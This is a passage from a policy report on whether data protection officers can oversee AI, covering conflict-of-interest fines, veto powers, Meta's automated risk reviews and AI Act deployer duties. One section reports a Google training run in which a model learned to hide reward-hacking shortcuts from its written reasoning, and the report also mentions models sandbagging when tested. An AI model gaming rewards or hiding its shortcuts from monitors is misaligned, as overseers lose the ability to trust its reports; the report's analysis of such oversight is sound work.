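| Italy: a public body, April 2024 | Several key posts, which also left too little time | €6,000 |
| Austria: a Covid-19 laboratory, published January 2025 | Managing director | €5,000 |
| Estonia: Asper Biogene, January 2025 | Member of the management board | €5,000 of a total of €85,000 |
| Poland: Toyota Bank, January 2025 | Subordinate of the IT security director | €132,000, partly for undocumented profiling |
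| Norway: Telenor, March 2025 | A legal role | NOK 4 million (about €333,000), partly for other failings |
| Croatia: a company, 2025 | Procurator, a key decision-maker | €12,000 |
| Croatia: a business information publisher, 2025 | Director | €40,000, partly for misclassifying personal data |

Most of these were simple cases in which a person who ran the organisation was also supposed to supervise it. Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* reports that the Austrian laboratory had about 200 employees on average; it therefore had other people it could appoint. None of the fines concerned AI duties, and several are small enough for a company to treat as a routine expense.

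The Norwegian case is the most useful guide for a firm considering AI duties for its DPO. Partene explains that the company gave its DPO a legal role without first assessing possible conflicts, and that no document excluded the DPO from decisions about processing. The legal role might have influenced such decisions, and without records there was no guarantee that it had not. A firm that gives its DPO AI work should therefore first write down which decisions the DPO will not take and who will take them.

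In the Polish case, the problem was the DPO's place in the hierarchy. A DPO who works under an IT security director has to criticise their own manager's systems. A DPO who worked under a head of AI would have the same difficulty, even if their duties were purely advisory.

### Eight AI duties

No court has yet ruled on whether AI duties conflict with the officer's role, so the assessments below apply the general test for conflicts of interest. They assume that the AI systems process personal data, as most AI tools that organisations buy do.

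| Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an inventory of AI systems | Compatible | The officer records other people's decisions |
| Training staff | Compatible | Training on data protection is already part of the DPO's work |
| Advising on an assessment | Compatible | Advice leaves the decision to management |
| Writing the assessment | Doubtful | The officer would later have to judge their own text |
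| Choosing training data | Incompatible | The choice of data is part of the means of processing |
| Approving a use | Incompatible | Approval decides whether the organisation pursues a purpose |
| Accepting residual risk | Incompatible | The decision belongs to management |
| Leading AI adoption | Incompatible | The leader proposes purposes and selects tools |

The EDPS recommends that the DPO of an EU institution keep its central register of data processing, although the institution remains responsible for the accuracy of the entries. Bird & Bird's *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines on Data Protection Officers* notes that WP29's guidelines do not prevent a DPO from maintaining such records. An AI inventory is very similar, and a DPO could keep one on the same terms without a conflict of interest. A conflict would arise if staff could use only the tools on the list and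 the DPO decided what went on it, because the DPO would then be approving tools.

The content of training matters too. A DPO can teach radiologists when to distrust the tumour tool, but a course meant to increase the number of scans the tool reads would be part of the rollout.

Writing the assessment is the hardest duty to classify. The DPO's job is to check the controller's DPIA, not to write it. A DPO who writes it does not necessarily determine purposes and means, since a manager could decide those and ask the DPO only to describe them. But in practice the author chooses which risks to mention and which safeguards to propose, and management may sign the assessment unchanged, which leaves the DPO checking their own work.

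A hospital with a small staff might reply that if the DPO doesn't write the assessment, nobody competent will. In that case, the DPO could supply a template and questions for the radiology department to fill in, then comment on the answers. This takes the radiologists more time, but they are the ones who know how the tool is used.

The choice of training data directly affects privacy. If a recruitment firm wants to train a model on old job applications, someone must decide how many years of applications to use and whether to include rejected candidates. A DPO can say that ten years is excessive, but one who chooses five years instead has made a decision that the DPO is supposed to review.

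It is debatable whether the power to approve AI tools gives a DPO a conflict of interest. A DPO who can only refuse does not select a purpose, and a lawyer could argue that a veto simply enforces the law. The counter-argument is that a DPO who can refuse every version but one has in effect chosen that version. Many firms could fix the problem by changing their software. If a request for a new AI tool needs the DPO to click "approve", the firm can replace that button with a field for advice and send the request to a named manager for decision.

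On residual risk, the EDPS says explicitly that an institution cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to its DPO, because this would give the DPO authority over purposes and means. The Belgian authority took the same view of risk decisions in the Proximus case. It accepted an arrangement in which the DPO analysed the risks of a data breach and gave advice, and the business then made the final decision and told the DPO the result. A hospital could do the same with the tumour tool. The DPO would comment on the risk to patients, the medical director would accept or reject that risk, and the DPO would receive a copy of the decision.

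A DPO who is also head of AI adoption fails the test most clearly, because that job is to find uses for AI and choose tools for them. The job also gives the DPO a personal stake in adoption. If the company measures its head of adoption by how many departments use AI, every objection they raise as DPO counts against their own results.

Some conflicts are occasional, such as when a DPO has to review a tool they earlier helped a department select. The EDPS recommends that the DPO step aside in such cases and let a deputy or another person with equivalent independence take over. But many DPOs have no deputy, and a DPO who had to step aside from most AI reviews would not be overseeing AI.

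### Self-review without personal data

All these conclusions depend on personal data being involved. Without it, the officer has no purposes and means of processing to determine, so the specific prohibition in X-FAB does not apply.

Suppose the hypothetical developer asks its DPO to set a limit on its new model's ability to break into computer networks. The DPO decides that the company may release the model if, with its safeguards on, it breaks into a simulated network in fewer than three out of ten attempts of up to an hour each. The model succeeds twice, and the company releases it. Six months later, the board asks the DPO to audit whether the limit was strict enough.

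An honest audit would embarrass the DPO by exposing two mistakes in the original testing. The first was to rely on a single attempt, when an attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The second was to set too short a time limit, given that the strongest model in the UK government's test of a hardened network took a median of more than 15 hours. The DPO has a strong incentive to overlook both mistakes, or to describe them as reasonable at the time.

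But the simulated network contains no personal data, so the DPO has not determined the purposes or means of processing any. Under the narrow test, there is no conflict. There would also be none if an officer set the pressure limits for an AI system at a chemical plant and then audited them.

The judgment's wider phrase, on duties that could impair the DPO's functions, helps only a little because those functions are the ones in the GDPR. A DPO who is lenient about their own cyberattack limit may still review the chatbot's privacy well. A court could find an impairment if the AI work took up too much time, or if the DPO became so committed to the release that they were lenient about its privacy problems, but neither argument addresses the bad audit itself.

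The GDPR might also apply if the company enforces its limit by scanning users' conversations. The DPO who sets the limit may then influence what the company scans, which makes the Belgian bank decision relevant. This depends on how the company enforces the limit, not on how dangerous the model is.

The gap exists because the court had to interpret a data protection law. A company therefore cannot treat a finding of no conflict under Article 38(6) as proof that its AI overseer is independent. It needs its own rule, for example that nobody audits a limit, test or safeguard that they set, designed or approved. It could put this rule in the DPO's job description. Since the CJEU told national courts to consider internal policies, the rule might carry some weight in a dispute, though probably only if the DPO's data protection work was also affected.

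### Less data or more

A DPO with AI duties can face another kind of conflict even if they never check their own work. AI testing often works better with more data, but the GDPR's principle of data minimisation favours less. The international law firm CMS describes this tension as a possible conflict of interests for privacy professionals who take on AI governance, although it thinks they can play a valuable role.

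Bias testing is a good example. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans with confirmed tumours and the tool misses 10% of them. Sixty of the scans come from patients of one ethnic minority, and the tool misses nine of those, or 15%. The higher rate could reflect bias or chance. If the true miss rate were 10% for everyone, a group of 60 would produce nine or more misses about one time in seven. With 90 misses in 600 such scans, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

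To find out, the hospital would need about ten times as many scans from that group, and it would have to record each patient's ethnicity, which is sensitive data under the GDPR. A DPO who thinks only of data minimisation might advise against recording it, and the hospital would then never learn whether its tool fails some patients more often than others.

Misuse monitoring creates the same tension over how long to keep data. An attacker may prepare a break-in over six weeks, asking a chatbot about one piece of software in the first week and for help with a script in the fourth. Each request looks harmless. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, it never holds the whole sequence. If it keeps them for a year, it has a better chance of noticing the pattern, but it also stores the medical worries and family quarrels of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

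This is a conflict between aims, not a conflict of interests in the X-FAB sense, because the officer is not reviewing their own decision. DPOs already weigh privacy against other legitimate needs, because data minimisation requires a judgement about what is necessary.

There is a good argument for having one person weigh these duties against each other. If the DPO is responsible only for privacy and an AI officer only for misuse, each can ask for too much, because neither will be blamed for the other's failures. Management then hears two one-sided cases and may choose whichever is cheaper. Someone responsible for both has a reason to look for a solution that serves both. The developer might delete most conversations after 30 days and keep longer records only for accounts that have triggered a warning. The hospital might record ethnicity only for the trial, store it separately from patients'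 names and delete it after the analysis.

Two officers who talk to each other could reach the same solutions as one officer with both roles, and the board could see where they disagree. When one person weighs both aims, the board sees only the result. The officer's protection from dismissal probably does not cover the AI work, so a cautious officer may favour data protection when the two aims conflict. Under the Belgian bank decision, the officer may advise on how long to keep conversations but should not set the period.

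The argument for a single officer is strong at the hospital, because the patients who lose some privacy belong to the same group that benefits from a fairer tool. It is weaker at the developer, because the users whose conversations the company keeps are mostly not the people an attack would harm. The developer's board should hear the case for each group from someone who is not also responsible for the other.

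## Judging a model and stopping a release: the knowledge and powers needed

A board that asks someone to explain a model's risks relies on that person to understand the tests. The GDPR requires data protection officers (DPOs) to be experts in data protection law, but not in testing AI. They can advise against a release, but the GDPR doesn't give them the power to stop one. Training and outside help can make up for much of the missing knowledge. Giving DPOs the power to block releases is harder, because they would then share responsibility for the releases they allow.

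### What a DPO has to know

Article 37 of the GDPR requires an organisation to choose its DPO for professional qualities, especially expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and for the ability to carry out the tasks in Article 39. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on appropriate qualifications for a Data Protection Officer (GDPR)* points out that the GDPR does not define these qualities or prescribe any training. Each organisation decides how much its DPO needs to know, based on the complexity and scale of its data processing.

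The EDPS asks more of DPOs in the EU's institutions. Their expertise should include risk management and analysis, information technology and algorithmic systems. If an institution plans to use generative AI, its DPO should understand the system's life cycle, when and how it processes personal data, how its inputs and outputs work, and how the institution uses it to make decisions. A hospital could put nearly the same requirements in the job description of a DPO who reviews AI tools.

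The guidance bases the expertise required of a data protection officer on the institution's size and on the sensitivity, complexity and amount of personal data it processes. By that measure, a ten-person company that trains a model on virus genomes needs a less expert officer than a city's payroll office, although the company's model could do far more harm.

### What an overseer of models has to judge

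Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model could help people make weapons, attack computer networks or manipulate others, whether the safeguards against misuse work, and whether people could lose control of the model. An overseer who reads such a report has to decide how much to trust each result.

Capability tests can easily understate what a model can do and so make it look safer than it is. Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have tried very hard. The overseer has to ask what tools, instructions and time the testers gave the model.

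Interpreting safeguard tests requires some statistics. Suppose testers try 50 times to make a chatbot help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. If each attempt had a 5.8% chance of success, all 50 would still fail one time in twenty. The result therefore does not rule out a success rate of nearly 6%, and at that rate an attacker who tried a few hundred times would almost certainly succeed. The evidence is even weaker if the testers only reworded one request 50 times, since a skilled attacker would try other methods.

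A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately perform below its ability. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate part on this problem. DPOs rarely deal with anything similar, because a customer database works the same way whether or not it is being audited.

The overseer doesn't have to be able to run these tests. Similarly, a director who chairs an audit committee doesn't have to do the bookkeeping, but has to know which questions would expose bad accounts. Some of a DPO's habits help here, such as asking for evidence and comparing what a document promises with what people do.

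### A 61% fall that was not an improvement

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, according to Google's longer report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

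In fact, features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 at the start of training would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
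| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts more than quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is much larger because it is based on word counts, and a model can admit to a shortcut in fewer or different words.

To read the figure correctly, an overseer had to know that it came from the model's reasoning, not its solutions, and that training had penalised that same reasoning. The model had therefore learned to write differently, whether or not it behaved differently. Checking the solutions themselves avoided this problem, and is how Google found the increase. The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the tasks the model attempted.

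Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The mistake occurred in a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

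If a company punishes departments for every data breach they report, they will report fewer breaches, and an experienced DPO would not mistake this for better security. But the DPO would probably not know that the same thing can happen when a model is trained, or that someone should check which text the penalty applied to. A DPO could learn this in an afternoon, but there are many similar problems, and new ones appear whenever developers change how they train models.

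### Keep, learn, redirect or buy

Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* cites a 2025–26 IAPP survey in which 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance responsibilities. That figure doesn't measure how well they understand AI. The evidence on their understanding is indirect and less encouraging, since technical expertise was the skill that respondents to ISACA's survey most often found lacking.

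Troester-Falk, who founded a privacy consultancy, proposes sorting AI work into four groups. Privacy staff keep the work they already do, such as judging whether a new use of data fits the purpose for which the organisation collected it. They learn enough about AI to ask questions that aren't on a standard privacy form. They pass technical work to the departments that should do it, and they help the organisation buy tools or outside assistance for work that nobody inside can do. Troester-Falk presents the scheme as provisional, with boundaries between the groups that vary by organisation.

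The division works best for a request to delete personal data. A privacy team already knows how to find a person's records and which suppliers hold copies, so it keeps that work. It has to learn that if a developer trained a model on the records, deleting them from a database does not remove what the model learned from them. Removal may require retraining or "unlearning" techniques, which Troester-Falk says many vendors have not implemented at scale. The privacy team doesn't have to develop a technique itself, but it does have to ask the vendor what deletion means for this system and how the vendor can prove it.

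Testing a recruitment tool for bias is harder to assign. Troester-Falk would let privacy staff require the test, while data scientists would choose the measures and run it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 40 men and 60 women are qualified, and the tool picks 30 people from each group, all of them qualified. A data scientist who compares the number of men and women selected will find no difference, but one who compares only the qualified applicants will find that the tool selected 75% of the men and 50% of the women. Because the data scientists choosing the measure may have helped to build the tool, whoever oversees them has to know that both measures exist and can give different results.

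Dividing the work helps least when the task is to find out whether an attacker can get round a frontier model's safeguards. Troester-Falk assigns adversarial testing to security staff and suggests outside testers for high-risk systems. This is a sensible division of labour, but the privacy team still has to judge whether the results are credible, and it lacks the experience to tell, for example, 50 varied attacks from 50 versions of the same one.

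Troester-Falk's frame does well at its aim of finding the right owner for each piece of work. Troester-Falk also warns privacy teams against absorbing technical work because the right department is overloaded or does not exist yet. But oversight requires someone who can check the owner's work, and the overseer keeps that duty after handing over a task. Buying independent advice can fill a gap in the overseer's knowledge if the overseer, not the team under review, chooses the outside expert and sets the questions.

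### From advice to the regulator

A DPO who understands the evidence and thinks a system is too dangerous can advise the firm, record a disagreement, press the firm to consult the regulator formally, or contact the regulator directly. The effect of each step depends heavily on whether the danger involves personal data.

A DPO can give unrequested advice, and the EDPS tells institutions to give it the same due consideration as advice they asked for. To advise well, the DPO needs the facts. The GDPR grants access to personal data and processing operations, but the logs of an attack on a simulated network usually contain neither. A developer could refuse to show its DPO those logs, or to give outside experts a copy of the model without its safeguards to test. The DPO would then have to base the advice on whatever summary the engineers supplied.

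If management rejects the DPO's advice, the DPO can record the disagreement. According to Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body*, the European regulators recommend that organisations document why they rejected the advice, though the 2023 survey found that most do not always do so.

A written record of why a company rejected a warning has force because a regulator may read it later. A company that overruled a warning about leaked phone numbers cannot easily tell the data protection authority that it did not know about them. If the warning was about a pathogen, that authority has no reason to ask for the record. The record might still matter to the board or to a court after an accident, so a company would do well to require written reasons for rejecting a warning on any subject.

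Under Article 36 of the GDPR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a controller must in practice consult the regulator before processing starts only if a high risk remains despite the safeguards, as the Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* confirms. The article's wording is broader. It requires consultation if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could describe almost any risky project.

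The controller sends the regulator the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards and the DPO's contact details. If the regulator thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in a complicated case. It can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. Member states may require prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, including for public health, so a public hospital in some countries might need the regulator's approval before it could use an AI tool.

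The requirement to consult the regulator is the closest the GDPR comes to letting an outsider stop a system before launch, but the controller, not the DPO, decides whether to consult. If managers conclude that a filter has reduced the risk from high to moderate, they can skip the consultation over the DPO's objection, although the regulator may later disagree.

A danger that does not involve personal data falls outside the DPIA, so it cannot trigger a consultation with the regulator. Even if privacy problems trigger one, the regulator can object only to an infringement of the GDPR. It might delay a release by stopping the developer from training on users' conversations, but it could not object that the model is too good at breaking into networks.

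The DPO can also contact the regulator directly, since Article 39 makes the DPO its contact point and allows consultation on other matters where appropriate. Reporting that an email agent reads private messages without permission may lead to an investigation. But if the DPO reports that a model can correct mistakes in growing a pathogen, the regulator has no legal power to act and probably has no one who can assess the claim. The DPO is also bound by confidentiality, and the company may say that the test results were trade secrets unrelated to data protection. The EU's AI Office would be a better recipient, but the GDPR gives the DPO no formal channel to it.

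### Meta's product risk review

Meta shows that a privacy review can grow to cover other dangers, but that much then depends on the company. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), product teams once could not release updates to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them. The GDPR does not give DPOs this power.

The review comes from orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company, then called Facebook, settled with the FTC over users' privacy in 2012. When the FTC accused it of breaking the 2012 order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order lasting 20 years (FTC, 2019). The company must review the privacy of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions.

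The order also protects the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. An independent committee of the board approves their appointment, and only that committee, not the chief executive, can remove them. The officers and the chief executive must each certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and can face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, checks the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what management says. In some respects these guarantees are stronger than a DPO's, though they apply to one company and arose from its misconduct.

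Over time, Meta's reviewers also began to assess harm to children, violent content and the spread of falsehoods, which the company groups under "integrity". In *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a recorded IAPP interview, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer discussed why privacy served so well as the basis for this wider process. The choice is understandable, since a company that already has to examine every product for one kind of harm can examine it for others with little extra work.

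In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet. The team would then confirm that it had met them. People would review a project only in some cases, such as when it involved new risks or the team asked for their opinion. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. According to EMARKETER, The Information had reported earlier that year that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

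Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions no person had reviewed. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. According to an internal announcement seen by NPR, decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so European users might notice less of the change.

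Critics doubted that the product teams would judge themselves strictly. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. The campaign group EPIC argued that such assessments need expertise in several disciplines, and pointed to Meta chatbots that had engaged in sexual conversations with minors.

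That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in the teams that review products for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that replacing manual reviews with a consistent, automated process had made the results more accurate. Meta apparently also merged the DPO's office into a larger compliance unit run from London, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, an account pieced together from press reports about a leaked memo.

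Meta has since presented the change as a success. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes a company-wide review of privacy, safety and security in which AI usually makes the first pass and experts check its work. Protti says risks are now found earlier, while engineers are still writing code, but publishes no error rates. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports reviews of about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If AI settled 90% of them, people would examine about 180. Certain new AI products that existing rules do not cover go to senior experts, whose decisions become rules for later cases.

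Meta has 1,800 reviews a month, so some automation is reasonable. Staff who retype the same answers about a new button have less time to review a chatbot aimed at teenagers. But the system relies on the product team's answers to decide which projects are routine, and a team that has not noticed a danger will not report it. If a sample of the automated decisions were audited and Meta published the results, the public could see how often this happens.

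The order that created Meta's review process requires it to cover privacy, but not the other checks Meta chose to add. If Meta drops or weakens its AI safety checks, it may break other laws but not the order. An organisation that adds AI oversight to its DPO's work would have the same problem, because the law would protect only the data protection work.

### Should the overseer have a veto?

The case for a veto is strongest when a release cannot be undone and most of the harm would fall on people outside the firm. Suppose a two-week pause would cost a developer €10 million in lost sales, and there is a 1% chance that its model has a flaw that would cause €2 billion of harm. The expected harm is €20 million, so the pause is worthwhile for society if further tests have a better than even chance of finding the flaw. But the developer would lose the full €10 million by pausing, and if it had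 to compensate only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss from the flaw would be €2 million. An executive who considers only the company's money will therefore release the model, and an adviser without a veto can only object.

The figures are invented, but the imbalance is common. The imbalance is smaller at a hospital, which has to face the patients its tumour tool has failed, so advice alone can achieve more there.

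The usual objection to a veto is that it turns the overseer into a decision-maker, who then has past approvals to defend. The X-FAB test covers this problem only for personal data, but the same practical problem arises when the overseer judges a model's hacking ability.

A veto may also lead engineers to stop looking for problems themselves because they expect the officer to catch them, or to tell the officer less because an awkward result could block the launch. An adviser without a veto may hear more of the truth. But engineers have little reason to prepare careful evidence for someone management routinely ignores, and the current and former Meta employees who spoke to NPR thought that losing human approval would weaken the review.

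A large enough company can solve the independence problem by giving one person the veto and having someone else, who has no part in those decisions, audit them. The veto-holder loses some independence, but the company keeps an independent check. A small firm may not have two people who understand the subject, and giving both jobs to its DPO would recreate the conflict.

A power to pause avoids much of this. The overseer could stop a release for a fixed time, say two weeks, and send the disagreement to the board or a named executive, who would have to decide in writing. The overseer would then mostly be auditing the result of someone else's judgement. A pause would also fit the DPO's role better than a veto, though no court has considered such a pause. It would need a time limit, because an officer who could renew it indefinitely would in effect have a veto. However, a determined board could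 wait two weeks and go ahead with the release, with only a written record against it.

The overseer could also have the final word on the quality of the evidence, but not on the acceptable level of risk. An executive would still decide whether a 1% chance of serious harm is tolerable, but could not rely on that figure if the overseer found the test behind it unsound. In the Google case, such an overseer would have refused to accept the 61% fall as evidence that the model took fewer shortcuts, and would have asked to see the solutions. If the board wanted to go ahead without them, it would have to record that it lacked valid evidence. Few DPOs could use this power well today, because it takes technical judgement that they don't need to have to be appointed.

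## Combining the roles in organisations that buy and use AI

A small firm that uses one or two AI tools to assess people can reasonably make its DPO the AI governance officer too, as long as the DPO gets extra time and a manager makes the decisions. A hospital group with 40 AI systems cannot, because one person has neither the time nor the clinical knowledge to oversee them all. Professional bodies disagree about the organisations in between, many of which have already given AI work to their privacy staff.

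### How common the arrangement is

The IAPP's 68% figure for privacy professionals who have taken on AI governance comes from a salary survey. More than 1,600 people from over 60 countries answered it in March and April 2025, and at least 77% of them held an IAPP certificate (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*). The IAPP represents privacy professionals and certifies people in both privacy and AI governance, so it gains when employers treat the two as one career.

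Having "taken on responsibilities" could mean running a company's whole AI programme or reading one chatbot contract a year. It is also unclear who the 68% covers. According to *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance, 36% of all respondents had AI duties, and 98% of those also worked in privacy. If 68% of all privacy staff in the sample had AI duties, then only about half the respondents worked in privacy, which would be odd in a survey by a privacy association. The figure may describe a subgroup, such as privacy staff who have duties in other fields. A year earlier, the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) reported that 55% of privacy professionals worked in a function with AI governance duties.

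Privacy staff take part in AI governance more often than they lead it. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people, about a quarter of them at organisations based in Europe. The privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, the same share as legal and compliance, while IT had it in 17%. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* attributes a much higher figure, 67%, to recent IAPP research. Unless that figure comes from a newer survey, it looks like a mix-up with another result in the 2025 report, which found that 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act where privacy led.

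The IAPP takes that confidence as a sign that privacy is one of the better places for the work, since the share was 52% overall and only 36% where IT led. But people answered before the Act was in force. Privacy staff may feel more confident because they are used to EU regulation, whether or not anyone has checked their organisation's AI tools more carefully.

These figures don't separate DPOs from other privacy staff. At Randstad, a recruitment company that the IAPP uses as a case study, the joint legal and data protection department runs AI governance because in 2018 it was the first to notice the legal problems. A steering committee takes the key decisions and a separate board considers ethics. A DPO could work alongside such a department while only giving advice.

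### Two DPO federations disagree

Rámiš and Nonnemann, in an essay for the EFDPO, make the fullest case for giving both roles to one person. They argue that the DPO is independent, that there is too little work for a separate full-time post, and that the DPO already knows the organisation, including departments that do not think of themselves as handling data. A newcomer would need months to build up the DPO's contacts. Organisations that must appoint a DPO, such as hospitals and public authorities, are also likely to be among the first to use AI on a large scale. Their DPOs have to keep track of AI use anyway, because it affects data protection risks.

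Rámiš and Nonnemann compare the two jobs and find that they require mostly the same skills: reading contracts, maintaining records, reviewing assessments and delivering unwelcome conclusions. The AI role also requires knowledge of copyright and product law, and of technical subjects such as test data, bias and systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. In their view, a capable DPO can learn these subjects.

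The DPO's independence is the weakest argument for combining the roles, because a DPO's legal protection may not extend to the AI role. The DPO's knowledge of the organisation is a much better argument. If the DPO doesn't take on the AI role in a small firm, it usually falls to the manager who bought the tool, or to nobody, rather than to a trained AI specialist.

CEDPO, which also represents DPO associations, reached nearly the opposite conclusion while the AI Act was still a draft. Its *Opinion on the potential impact of the EU’s proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that DPOs should keep to data protection law. The opinion calls it "highly undesirable" for DPOs to manage large parts of both that law and the AI Act, and so become responsible for AI duties that do not involve personal data. CEDPO feared that firms would hand DPOs executive tasks and create a conflict of interest,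 and it asked legislators to consider a separate AI officer, a role the final Act did not create.

Yet CEDPO saw difficulties in dividing the work. If the DPO handled the parts of the AI Act that concern personal data and an AI officer handled the rest, two people would be working on compliance with the same law, with a risk of confusion, conflict and repetition. CEDPO's working group on AI returned to the question in July 2024 in a short paper by Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2024), *Is the DPO the right person to be the AI Officer*.

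Both federations speak for DPOs, so professional interest does not explain why they disagree. They differ more in their concerns, with CEDPO worried about how AI work would affect the DPO and the EFDPO essay focused on what AI oversight would look like without one.

The law firm CMS leaves each organisation to decide whether to combine the roles. It notes that privacy professionals already run impact assessments and work with legal, IT and business teams, but warns that they may burn out or lack technical knowledge. Its conditions for combining the roles are training, a written division of roles and reporting lines, and regular meetings between departments. It also recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The advice is sound, but CMS does not say how much AI one officer can oversee.

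### A university that wanted a new post

Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, recommends a dedicated AI officer, whose role it describes as "not an extension of existing IT or privacy functions". *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) bases this recommendation on a six-month pilot in which 300 students and staff used AI models from several suppliers through one platform. The engineers who ran it also decided which models to offer, who could use the expensive ones and when data could leave the EU. Nobody had the job of watching for changes in the suppliers' terms, so the team looked into them only when someone became suspicious.

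Huijts and Suilen conclude that technical staff lack the authority to make such choices for the institution, while privacy officers cannot judge whether a supplier's claims about a model are technically valid. The pilot is good evidence that the work exists and that someone needs to be responsible for it, but weaker evidence that a privacy officer could not do it, because Fontys did not try giving the work to one.

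Their AI officer would also approve and retire models, decide on access and plan budgets. Under the X-FAB test, a DPO could not make those decisions when they determine how the university uses personal data. Nor would the officer be an independent overseer under Rámiš and Nonnemann's distinction, because the officer would be running the system. Fontys would still need someone else to check the officer's work.

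The same account shows what a DPO could contribute there. A data protection assessment held back Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Fontys already had in its software licences, partly because the tool was unreliable. In December 2024, SURF, the Dutch education and research network, advised institutions against using Copilot after carrying out a DPIA, which found among other things that the tool invented personal data. SURF lowered its risk rating to medium the following September.

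The other detail is a mistake in the sample "model card" from Fontys, which documents each model on such a card to help it decide whether to offer the model. The sample card says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2024 and that its training data ends in January 2025. A model's training data cannot end after its release, and a careful DPO with no technical training could have spotted the error.

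### A deployer's duties under Article 26

Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The table shows who could perform each duty and what a DPO could add without deciding how the organisation uses personal data.

| Duty | Who should perform it | What the DPO could do |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | The department that uses the system | Check whether it does |
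| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Management | Advise on their training and authority |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls the data | The department | Question the choice, not make it |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents | The department and a named manager | Advise, and check the reports afterwards |
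| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | IT | Advise on how long and who has access |
| Tell workers and the people whom the system helps to assess | Human resources or the department | Draft or review the notice |
| Use the provider's information in the DPIA | The department | Advise, as the GDPR already requires |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Management | Act as contact point |

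Notices and logs are the tasks that best suit a DPO. DPOs already explain data use to the public, and the GDPR already limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. The draft Act required providers and deployers to keep logs for an "appropriate" period, which CEDPO found too vague. The final text sets a minimum of six months, but the organisation still has to justify keeping them longer.

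Suspending a system is the oversight task least suited to a part-time DPO. If a recruitment tool starts rejecting every applicant with a foreign degree, and it happens on a Monday when the DPO is not in until Thursday, the firm needs someone else who can switch the tool off. The DPO could instead write the instructions telling recruiters whom to call, and later check whether they called.

The DPO also cannot be the day-to-day human overseer. The overseer reads the tool's scores and overrules some of them, and so takes part in decisions about applicants. A DPO who did this could not independently review how the firm treats applicants' data.

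### The fundamental rights impact assessment

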